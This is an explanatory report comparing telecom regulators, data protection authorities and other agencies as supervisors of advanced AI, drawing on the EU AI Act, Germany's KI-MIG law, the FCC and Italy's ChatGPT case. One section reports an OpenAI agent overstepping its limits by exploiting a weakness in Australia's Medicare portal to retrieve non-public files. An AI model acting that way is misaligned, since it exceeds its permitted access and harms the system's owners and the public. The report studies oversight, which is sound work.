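# Which government agencies should oversee advanced AI, and should they give binding rulings in advance?

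## What AI supervision involves and who does it now

Governments supervise artificial intelligence in roughly the way they supervise medicines, banks and aircraft. A law sets duties for companies, and a public body checks whether they meet them. That body is a supervisor if it has legal power to demand information from companies that develop or use AI, test their systems, order changes or impose penalties. An advisory council without such powers is not a supervisor.

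Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the agents built on them, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. Much of the AI that agencies deal with is narrower, such as software that sorts job applications or reads X-rays. Laws often identify advanced models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can calculate that figure before anyone knows what the model can do.

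Governments now have to decide which agency should supervise advanced AI, and whether that agency should tell developers in advance if a rule applies, without being able to take the answer back.

### The five tasks

A supervisor has to learn what happened, test systems, decide whether a rule applies, stop dangerous activity and punish breaches. It can learn what happened from a company's mandatory reports, a whistleblower, an inspector or an outside complaint. Testing takes engineers, computers and access to the model. Deciding whether a rule applies is lawyers' work, though with AI the answer often depends on a technical fact. An agency can stop dangerous activity only if it can issue orders that a company must obey at once and has staff on duty at all hours to issue them. Punishing a breach requires evidence that will hold up in court.

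An agency can be good at one supervisory task and unable to do another. A consumer authority that litigates well may have no way to examine a model. A government testing institute may be able to identify a model's flaws but lack the power to keep it off the market.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, formally gives national authorities most of the tools to supervise AI. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, read a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties, and anyone may send them a complaint. But the law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, points out that an AI system's source code may be enormous, change all the time and be too hard for most of these authorities to interpret. To use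 their powers, the authorities would need agency capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that let an agency do its task.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

Some rules govern how a company develops a model. They require the company to test for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model from theft, or report when the model misbehaves. These rules apply to a handful of companies, and the evidence is on those companies' own computers. Other rules govern how people use a model, such as when a bank decides on loans or a hospital decides on treatments. They apply to every bank and hospital that buys the product, and the evidence is in loan files and patient records.

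Different agencies suit the two jobs. A bank supervisor already knows its banks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026), Australia's prudential regulator reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds and found that they were struggling to keep their security up to date with AI threats and relied too much on outside AI vendors. The regulator threatened to act against financial firms that fail to control the risk. This gives it real power over those firms, but it can influence a vendor's model only through the vendor's customers.

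The AI Act divides the work along the same line. National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products and services that people use, while the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Only the Commission can fine the provider of such a model. When one company supplies both the model and the system that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. CMS expects this to cause difficulty with agents. The AI Office would supervise a company selling an agent that runs on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up selling a near-identical agent on a rented model.

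### Who does the work now

Governments have turned mainly to five kinds of agency. A table of national choices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that last updated it in June 2026, has examples of each:

- Telecom regulators license networks and share out radio spectrum; Cyprus and Lithuania have put theirs in charge of AI, and Germany's government has chosen its own.
- Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, and a draft law in Luxembourg would give the lead to the one there.
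- Competition and consumer protection authorities go after cartels and misleading sales practices; the French government wants its own to coordinate all the other bodies.
- Sectoral regulators each look after one industry, such as medicines, banking or aviation, and Finland has spread AI supervision over a number of them.
- Dedicated AI authorities have no other business. Spain set one up in 2023, and Poland plans one.

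Italy fits none of these, since it gave the lead to its cybersecurity agency.

In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) of the ADAPT Centre, a research centre in Ireland, mapped 30 jurisdictions (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and found 72 bodies with a role under the Act. Twenty jurisdictions spread the work over existing authorities under a coordinator, eight concentrated it in one main body, and Bulgaria and Iceland had yet to define a structure. Of the 72 bodies, 41 were market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems on the market. Others coordinated the work or approved the organisations that certify products, and some had more than one role.

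The percentages partly describe plans. Cabas Arráiz lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries that concentrate the work, but in June the Future of Life Institute found that none of the three had appointed a market surveillance authority. He also lists the Netherlands, although a Dutch draft law from April would divide the work among ten sectoral authorities. The institute found that only nine of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, more than ten months after the deadline. Countries can concentrate the work in a new agency, as Spain did, or in an existing one, as Belgium expects to do with its regulator for post and telecoms.

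The figure of 2,000 in the title of the CMS article comes from a different way of counting. Under the AI Act, the authority that already checks a category of product also checks the AI inside that product. EU law has 38 such categories, from medical devices, toys and lifts to fertilisers and crystal glass. Financial supervisors likewise check the AI used by the banks and insurers they oversee. The lists that governments sent to the Commission include regional offices as well as national ones. The total therefore includes the occupational safety division of a regional agency in northern Finland, the Greek recycling agency and the inspectorate for economic activities in Madeira. A further 208 bodies protect fundamental rights and can demand documents.

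Cabas Arráiz counted the bodies with a dedicated role, while CMS counted every body that might have to apply the Act. His total still omits some, since Ireland alone has designated 15 market surveillance authorities. CMS's figure of 2,000 overstates how many authorities would oversee a developer of advanced AI, because the AI Office supervises its models. Many of the others may have little to do with AI, and the Greek recycling agency, for example, will probably never open an AI case. The concern is that when several authorities do open cases, each may interpret the same wording differently. The Commission can review a national measure when another country objects, but CMS still expects conflicting interpretations in the first years.

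Most of these bodies handle AI on top of a full workload. That creates a risk of mandate drift, in which an agency's work gradually moves away from the task the law gave it, through expansion, neglect or a change of priorities.

### Whether a rule applies at all

Before a company can obey a rule, it has to answer the scope question, which is whether the rule applies to the company, its model or a particular use. It may be unclear, for example, whether a start-up that retrains someone else's model counts as a developer, or whether a rule about products on the market covers an AI agent that a company runs only in-house. An agency can answer with general guidance, which explains publicly how it interprets the law and is usually not binding. It can also give an advance ruling, which tells one applicant, before the applicant acts, how the law applies to the facts stated. The ruling is binding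 if the agency must stand by it as long as the applicant told the truth and kept to those facts. Agencies can also make weaker commitments. In a no-action letter, agency staff write that they would not recommend enforcement if the applicant does what it describes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision and on agreed conditions, often with some protection from fines.

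A government should choose the agency and the form of its answers together, because the value of an answer depends on the agency's jurisdiction and knowledge. Where 15 authorities share the work, a binding ruling from one does not protect the developer from the other 14 unless the law makes them honour it. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a binding ruling. An agency that misunderstands a model can correct its guidance the next month, but it is bound by an error in a ruling for as long as the model stays in use. A government should therefore choose binding rulings only if its agency can get technical facts right the first time, and otherwise rely on guidance.

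### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on documents later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then found a weakness in the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely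 unacceptable".

The delay had three parts with different causes. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. Apparently nobody knew about it for up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to send an email about it, on 10 September, to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The news took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests models.

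A legal duty to report would have addressed the 29-day delay, but Australia had none that applied. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, both acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their own discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Any kind of agency could receive such reports if a law required it. Without such a law, the existing agencies had little basis for acting. A data protection authority looks for leaks of personal data, and no sign of one has emerged. A consumer authority had no customer or sale to investigate, and a telecom regulator oversees the networks that carried the traffic, not the AI company. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, however, did hear fairly early, on 15 September.

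A reporting duty would not have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that developers are best placed to see how their models behave. A supervisor can require a developer to watch its agents and check that it does, but it can hardly watch them itself. As for the last nine days, the review found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and not for novel incidents of this kind. A new agency would fix this failing inside government only if the right people knew to call it.

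No public body could have stopped the agent on the day, because the breach happened between about four and five in the morning and no public body issues orders that quickly. Stopping it would have required setting conditions beforehand on how OpenAI ran its agents. The difference between supervising models and supervising their uses matters here because the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A body that checks products on the market, or the use of AI by hospitals, would have acted too late. Only rules on development could have covered those runs, and the supervisor would have needed some leverage over an American company. Australia plans to use access to its market as leverage by applying the new standards to every frontier developer that wants to operate there, according to ABC News' *Australia to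 launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

Punishment is the least clear part of supervision. ABC News reported that the breach may not have broken any Australian law, and some researchers doubted that it was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's archived code had directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. But OpenAI's notice described a security vulnerability that had let the model read internal files, and the government's security staff confirmed that a vulnerability existed. Even so, a prosecutor would have to prove an offence under computer intrusion laws written with human intruders in mind. The government's reviewers suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

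Until November, Australia relied on existing agencies, each responsible for AI harms in its own field. The AI Safety Institute's role was to monitor, test and share information, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In November the government announced a dedicated regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents rapidly. Testing would stay with the AI Safety Institute, inside the industry department, so the regulator would depend on another body's engineers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, told Information Age that the plan did not yet show where people able to do that work would come from.

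## Telecom regulators as AI supervisors

The case for having a telecom regulator supervise AI rests on the agency's staff and methods. Telecom regulators employ engineers who can test equipment, as well as lawyers, because they have to measure whether transmitters interfere with each other. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) already checks radio equipment under EU product law, and the AI Act uses the same method. The agency's *Market surveillance* describes how it samples products on the market, reads the technical documents, follows up complaints and acts when a product breaks the rules. An agency that has done this with routers knows the procedure, though it still has to learn what to look for in a language model.

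Telecom regulators also act before anything has gone wrong, whereas competition authorities mostly investigate abuses afterwards. A telecom regulator attaches conditions to a licence before the operator starts service, and EU law lets it make a dominant operator open its network to rivals even if the operator has broken no rule. Advanced AI should also be regulated in advance, because an agent can do its damage within an hour.

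Most countries have only a few large network operators, and the telecom regulator deals with them regularly. The developers of advanced AI are a similarly small group. An official who speaks to the same companies every month knows whom to call and notices when one company's account differs from another's. Many telecom regulators also have experience with several mandates, such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, post and railways as well.

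The comparison with telecoms is weakest on the regulator's leverage. A telecom operator needs frequencies, masts and cables inside the country, and the regulator can threaten its licence. OpenAI can reach German users without any of these, so any power a telecom regulator has over an AI developer must come from a new law.

### Why Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur

Germany is the largest EU country to make this choice, and its digital ministry considered several alternatives first. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Richter, 2026), sent to the cabinet, includes an opinion listing them by the Normenkontrollrat, a council that checks the costs of German bills. A new authority would have required a treaty involving the federal states, and the ministry dropped the idea for lack of time. Leaving everything to the states would have made it harder to apply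 the law uniformly. The ministry also considered giving some of the work to the federal data protection commissioner, but feared unclear boundaries and several contact points for each company. It expected savings at the Bundesnetzagentur, which also enforces newer EU laws on data sharing.

Lack of time is a reason to use an existing body instead of creating a new agency, but not a reason to choose a telecom regulator in particular. The overlap with other digital laws does favour a telecom regulator, although a data protection authority could claim a similar overlap.

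The resulting law, known as KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. It creates no new duties for companies and only divides the work among authorities, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The text of the law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for everything it does not give to someone else:

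| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Staff management, education, critical infrastructure, radio equipment and whatever no other row covers | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes | An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The authority that already checks the product |
| Regulated business of banks, insurers, payment firms and crypto firms | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
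| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities of the federal states |
| Any AI that a state's own bodies use, for example its police or schools | The authority that state law names |

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls this a hybrid approach and argues that companies keep the contacts they already know. The media are an exception because, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the constitution requires media supervision to stay neutral towards the state. The media authorities of the federal states therefore do this job.

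Enforcement is weaker for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it can enforce the law only with the finance ministry's consent. If the two do not agree by a deadline, the case passes to the finance ministry for a decision, even though the tax authority is subordinate to it.

The AI Office in Brussels, not the Bundesnetzagentur, oversees advanced models. The German agency will deal with those models mainly as components of other companies' products, such as a hiring tool that runs on a licensed model. Its record will therefore be weak evidence on whether a telecom regulator could oversee OpenAI.

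### The coordination centre, service desk and sandbox

Under the law, the Bundesnetzagentur also helps the other authorities through a coordination centre, which gives them expert advice on complex decisions when they ask, prepares training and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. An inspectorate that finds AI in a lift could then get help from someone who understands the software. This is a sensible way to address the shortage of specialists, provided that the centre can hire enough of them itself. But the centre cannot impose its answer on an authority that interprets the law differently.

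The AI Service Desk offers companies guidance and an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. The tool helps small companies judge whether their systems fall within the scope of the rules, but its estimate is not an advance ruling.

The regulatory sandbox comes closer to a commitment, because under the AI Act participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are not fined. Germany's data protection authorities expect this protection to decide whether companies use the sandbox. Small and medium-sized companies, universities and research institutes have priority there. A company may also test a high-risk system in real conditions outside the sandbox if it submits a plan. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved. This protects applicants from a slow agency, but it also allows tests that an overworked agency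 has never examined.

### Telecom regulators in other EU countries

Slovenia planned a similar division of work, according to the head of its telecom regulator (Newman, 2025, *AI companies in Slovenia to face four regulatory authorities, telecom head says*). The telecom and media authority would enforce the AI Act, and three other authorities would be responsible for insurance, finance and data protection. Cyprus and Lithuania have also chosen their telecom regulators, and Belgium expects to.

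In Slovenia and Germany, the telecom regulator supervises the AI that specialised authorities do not. A government that chooses a telecom regulator gets a coordinator with engineers, but companies still have to deal with several authorities.

### The objections in Germany

The sharpest criticism came from Germany's state data protection authorities. In a press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025), they warned of a "massive weakening" of fundamental rights. They sought to supervise only the most sensitive systems, those used by police, border guards and courts. They argued that the AI Act had already assigned them this role and that German lawmakers could not give it to anyone else.

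The legal dispute is over one article, which lets a country choose either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions as those in the EU's directive on police data. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a joint opinion of the federal and state data protection authorities, interprets the second option as an authority that already held powers under that directive. Germany's chamber is new, so if the DSK is right, the chamber's decisions may have no legal basis, as Simmons & Simmons points out. But other language versions of the Act allow a broader reading, and the firm expects the question to come up once the chamber starts to enforce the law.

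The government created the chamber to address the worry about independence. The law forbids the chamber to seek or accept instructions, requires it to report to parliament every year, and puts staff who work for it under its members alone. But those members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. According to the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), they also run the rest of the agency, part of which the digital ministry supervises. They must therefore refuse instructions as chamber members while accepting the ministry's direction in some of their other work. This is possible, but a separate leadership would have been a better safeguard.

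The data protection authorities also complained of duplication. They keep their powers over personal data, so a police force that buys facial recognition software now has two supervisors for one system. The government replied that dividing AI supervision would lead to conflicting interpretations and make agencies compete for scarce AI specialists. It added that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. The federal commissioner rejected this as a problematic generalisation in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (BfDI, 2026), and noted that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its model for sensitive uses. Some overlap would have remained whichever side won. The government's best argument is the shortage of specialists, since Germany has 17 state data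 protection authorities besides the federal one, and few could hire a team that understands AI models.

The final law met one of the critics' objections by leaving AI in state police forces and schools to state authorities. The first draft had let the Bundesnetzagentur supervise these systems, which the DSK considered unconstitutional because policing and schools are matters for the states. A company that sells the same software to several state police forces may now have to deal with a different supervisor in each state.

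Who decides when authorities disagree is still an open question. The DSK wanted the final say on data protection, with its decisions binding the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal commissioner proposed binding guidelines for ordinary cases and compulsory consultation in difficult ones. The bill only required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities in matters that touched on data protection. EU case law adds a duty to cooperate in good faith, but Simmons & Simmons find no binding procedure in the final law for settling a conflict. EU privacy law has such a procedure, in which a European board resolves disputes between national authorities. Without something similar, neither BaFin nor a data protection authority would be bound by an advance ruling from the Bundesnetzagentur.

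Business groups were divided on the structure. The German chambers of commerce found the rules on it partly opaque (DIHK, 2026). In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed concentrating supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and asked for capable authorities to be built up quickly. Researchers at the Weizenbaum-Institut approved of using an existing independent federal agency. The government has promised to evaluate the arrangement within three years.

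Telecom regulators may also lack the relevant expertise. Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *AI Regulation in Telecommunications*, compared laws in ten countries and found that telecom rules deal mainly with conventional cybersecurity. The rules rarely cover problems such as biased algorithms, opaque decisions or models that become less accurate over time, even though operators increasingly run their networks with AI. The study examined laws, not the people who enforce them, and telecom regulators apply different rules under the AI Act. Still, the finding weakens the claim that supervising networks has prepared these agencies to supervise AI.

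### The FCC and state AI laws

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has tried to enter AI policy without a law assigning it that role. On 30 September 2025 it published two notices about obstacles to building networks, mainly local permits. In one sentence of the notice on wired networks, it asked whether state or local limits on AI were "effectively prohibiting" telecom services. In the notice on wireless networks, it asked the public for legal theories under which it could override such limits, according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight. The request suggests that the agency was unsure of its legal theory.

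That theory rests mainly on section 253 of the Communications Act. The section, quoted in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide a telecommunications service, and the FCC can set aside rules that do. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* reports that the agency's chair, Brendan Carr, argued that heavy state regulation of AI might have this effect and also pointed to section 332, which covers mobile services.

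Operators use AI to manage traffic and catch fraud, but section 253 would apply only if a state restricted that use so severely that it effectively kept an operator from providing the service. The trade association INCOMPAS defended the inquiry on roughly this narrow ground, saying it targeted matters such as network management and did not regulate AI models in general. On that reading, the theory is defensible but would leave nearly every state AI law in place.

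The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, urged the FCC in a letter of 18 December 2025 not to preempt state AI laws. They listed state laws on matters such as AI-set rents, new consumer scams and the right to opt out of automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related" to the entry or operation of telecom networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. They regard AI as software and an information service, outside the FCC's power over telecommunications. They wrote that if section 253 covered decisions made by software, the FCC would have to "regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). They also objected that the FCC's notice neither defined AI nor named any state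 law, so nobody could comment on it properly.

The attorneys general have the stronger argument. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, made the same case. He wrote that US law classifies even broadband as an information service, and that AI is further from telecommunications than broadband is. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, called the agency's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best".

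President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 went further, directing FCC chair Brendan Carr to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could make the FCC a supervisor in one respect, since developers would have to give it information. Carr agreed the next day to begin (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*), and he later said that the FCC was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

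Almost a year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) does not include any FCC action among the main attempts to override state laws. It lists the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The dispute is now moving to Congress. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but its Democratic sponsor wants stricter state laws to survive.

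Germany's parliament gave the Bundesnetzagentur a list of tasks and the powers to carry them out. Section 253 only lets the FCC remove state and local rules. It doesn't let the agency inspect an AI developer, test a model or fine anyone for an unsafe one. If the FCC had won on the broad theory, the United States would have lost state supervision without gaining federal supervision.

### The Medicare incident under a telecom regulator

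If Australia had put its telecom regulator in charge of AI before June 2026, with powers like those in the German law, and had required developers to report incidents, the regulator's easiest task would have been learning what happened. Many telecom regulators already take reports of network failures and know how to follow up when one is late. Once OpenAI had noticed the breach, it would have had an official to call rather than just a public mailbox.

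Testing would have been harder, because engineers who measure transmitters cannot readily explain why an agent looked for a weakness in a statistics portal. The regulator would have had to borrow people from the AI Safety Institute or hire outside experts, as the German bill allowed.

The German model would not have helped decide whether a rule applied, because it covers products on the market and not an agent that a developer runs in-house. In the EU, the AI Office would have been responsible for the case, if anyone was.

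Stopping the agent would have required conditions set in advance, and telecom regulators have long experience setting them. A regulator could have required OpenAI to monitor agents with internet access in real time and cut them off when they tried to get past a barrier. Issuing an order afterwards is slower. In Germany, an appeal usually suspends an agency's order unless the agency demands immediate compliance and gives reasons, though appeals over AI in products such as medical devices don't suspend the order.

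Telecom regulators are used to fighting large companies in court, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. But a regulator can fine a company only for breaching a duty, and the product rules would not have imposed one on OpenAI in this case.

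## Data protection authorities as AI supervisors

Data protection authorities in the EU enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people and predates ChatGPT by several years. When a chatbot first alarmed European officials, in March 2023, the AI Act was still a bill, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stepped in.

The authorities think this experience qualifies them to supervise AI more broadly. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, argued for this in Statement 3/2024 in July 2024. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, the Board asked governments to make data protection authorities the market surveillance authorities for AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes. It also asked governments to consider giving them the same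 role for other high-risk systems that affect people's personal data, and to make any that took on the role the single contact point for the public and for regulators abroad.

The Board's main argument was that its members have "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI on fundamental rights", as quoted in Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*. For example, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), the authority suspended a face recognition system for passengers at Milan's Linate airport because a central archive held the biometric data of more than 24,500 people, who had too little control over it. An inspector who checks whether a product works as documented might easily miss this problem, since the software could have recognised every face correctly and still broken the law.

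The Board also pointed out that AI systems process personal data throughout their life cycle, as PPC Land reported. Developers train models on web pages that contain names, users type in details about themselves and others, and the model may produce false statements about real people. A data protection authority will therefore be involved whichever agency a government puts in charge.

Data protection authorities already use powers that a new agency would have to learn to use. In 2025 Italy's Garante carried out 130 inspections and issued 506 corrective orders and penalties. Data protection authorities are also independent by law, and governments may not instruct them. This matters most when the government uses the AI, for example in policing, where the AI Act requires the supervisor to be particularly independent. Independence could matter for advanced AI too. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng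 verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a set of questions from Dutch parties to their government, the PRO party asked whether the European Commission could withstand lobbying and American pressure when it supervises the largest models.

### GDPR powers over AI developers

The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. A developer needs a legal ground for using personal data before it starts, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. It must tell people what it does with their data, build in safeguards and report leaks. A data protection authority can demand information, inspect premises and equipment, order changes and ban the processing of personal data altogether. For the most serious breaches, it can fine the developer up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is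 higher.

These duties apply during training, long before a product reaches the market, so they give data protection authorities some power over model development, which the AI Act otherwise leaves to the Commission. The Board noted that a general-purpose model may come under its members' supervision whenever it involves personal data.

But many of the most serious risks of advanced AI involve no personal data. A model could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid while its developer fully complied with the GDPR. Some agents do put personal data at risk, such as those that can read their user's email. The Dutch authority warned about the security of such agents in February 2026, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026). But an agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems may process no personal data. After OpenAI's models broke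 out in this way, Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, asked the Dutch government which bodies had the power to investigate such a danger and end it immediately. A data protection authority has that power only if the agent processes personal data.

### The Italian case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

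The bug was only one of the grounds for the order. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and had not properly informed the people concerned. It objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI meant it for older users.

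On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object, and correct or delete false data about them. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stricter age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media, with contents agreed in advance. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions. Its age check at that point relied on users to state their own date of birth.

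The order therefore changed a very widely used product within a month. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) rightly counts this as a success, even though the later fine did not last. Still, none of the nine conditions, which dealt with data, information and age, addressed what the model could do.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its turnover in 2023. The fine had three parts:

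- €9 million for failing to show that it had chosen a legal ground before training began, for informing people poorly and for launching without age checks.
- €5.68 million for mishandling the information campaign. OpenAI had placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing the contents with the authority.
- €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it, but to an authority that was not responsible.

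On the legal ground, the Garante found only that OpenAI lacked proof that it had chosen one in time. This leaves open whether a developer that prepares properly may train on public personal data. The Garante also ordered a new information campaign, this time lasting six months.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the Garante's whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had notified the company of the charges. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered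 finished.

The court held that the entire case should have moved to Ireland, because which authority is competent depends on the circumstances at the time of the final decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, so the authorities' own guidance helped to overturn the fine. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the reasons before considering an appeal.

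The court's rule avoids arguments over when each breach ended. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, objects that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the company had a base there. If Ireland lacks that power, no authority can punish the conduct. The analysis gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company without an EU base, which a dozen European authorities are investigating. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could escape all their pending fines by opening an office in one EU country in time. This would be a serious gap, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether it exists.

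Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations of ChatGPT, but only the Italian authority had issued a final decision about its launch. In the same month that OpenAI won in court, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though it largely upheld the findings against the company. Data protection authorities have been much more successful with urgent orders than with fines.

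### Ireland and Meta's training data

In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission got Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The Commission then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board issued in December. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

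The case ended without a fine or a formal order. The Irish authority also had stronger powers, which it used in August 2024 when it asked the High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the developer could not go ahead and pay a fine later. However, the authority was deciding whose data could be used to train a model, and training on fewer Facebook posts does not necessarily make a model less dangerous.

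### The Dutch plan

The Netherlands plans to give its data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), a larger share of AI supervision than most EU countries give theirs. The AP would have the broadest remit of the ten authorities in the draft law. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026) assigns it nearly all the practices that the AI Act bans, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and most high-risk uses, including those in education and recruitment. Banks, products and critical infrastructure would stay with the bodies that already supervise them.

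The government reasoned that many of these uses had no obvious supervisor, and that dividing them among several agencies would force each to build AI expertise from nothing. The AP already worked across all sectors. It had also coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, as its chair recalled in Security Management when he welcomed the plan. The government largely followed *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the joint advice of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, so the AP helped to design its own role. The Rijksinspectie, which supervises telecom networks and radio equipment, would share the coordination and serve as the contact point, a role the Board had wanted data protection authorities to have.

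Inside the AP, AI supervision would be separate from privacy enforcement and equal in rank. One board member would be responsible for it, and the AP could make no decision under the AI Act without that member's consent. This separation should stop the AP from treating every AI case as a privacy case. It also means the AP would have to build much of its AI supervision from scratch, which weakens the argument that an existing authority can start quickly.

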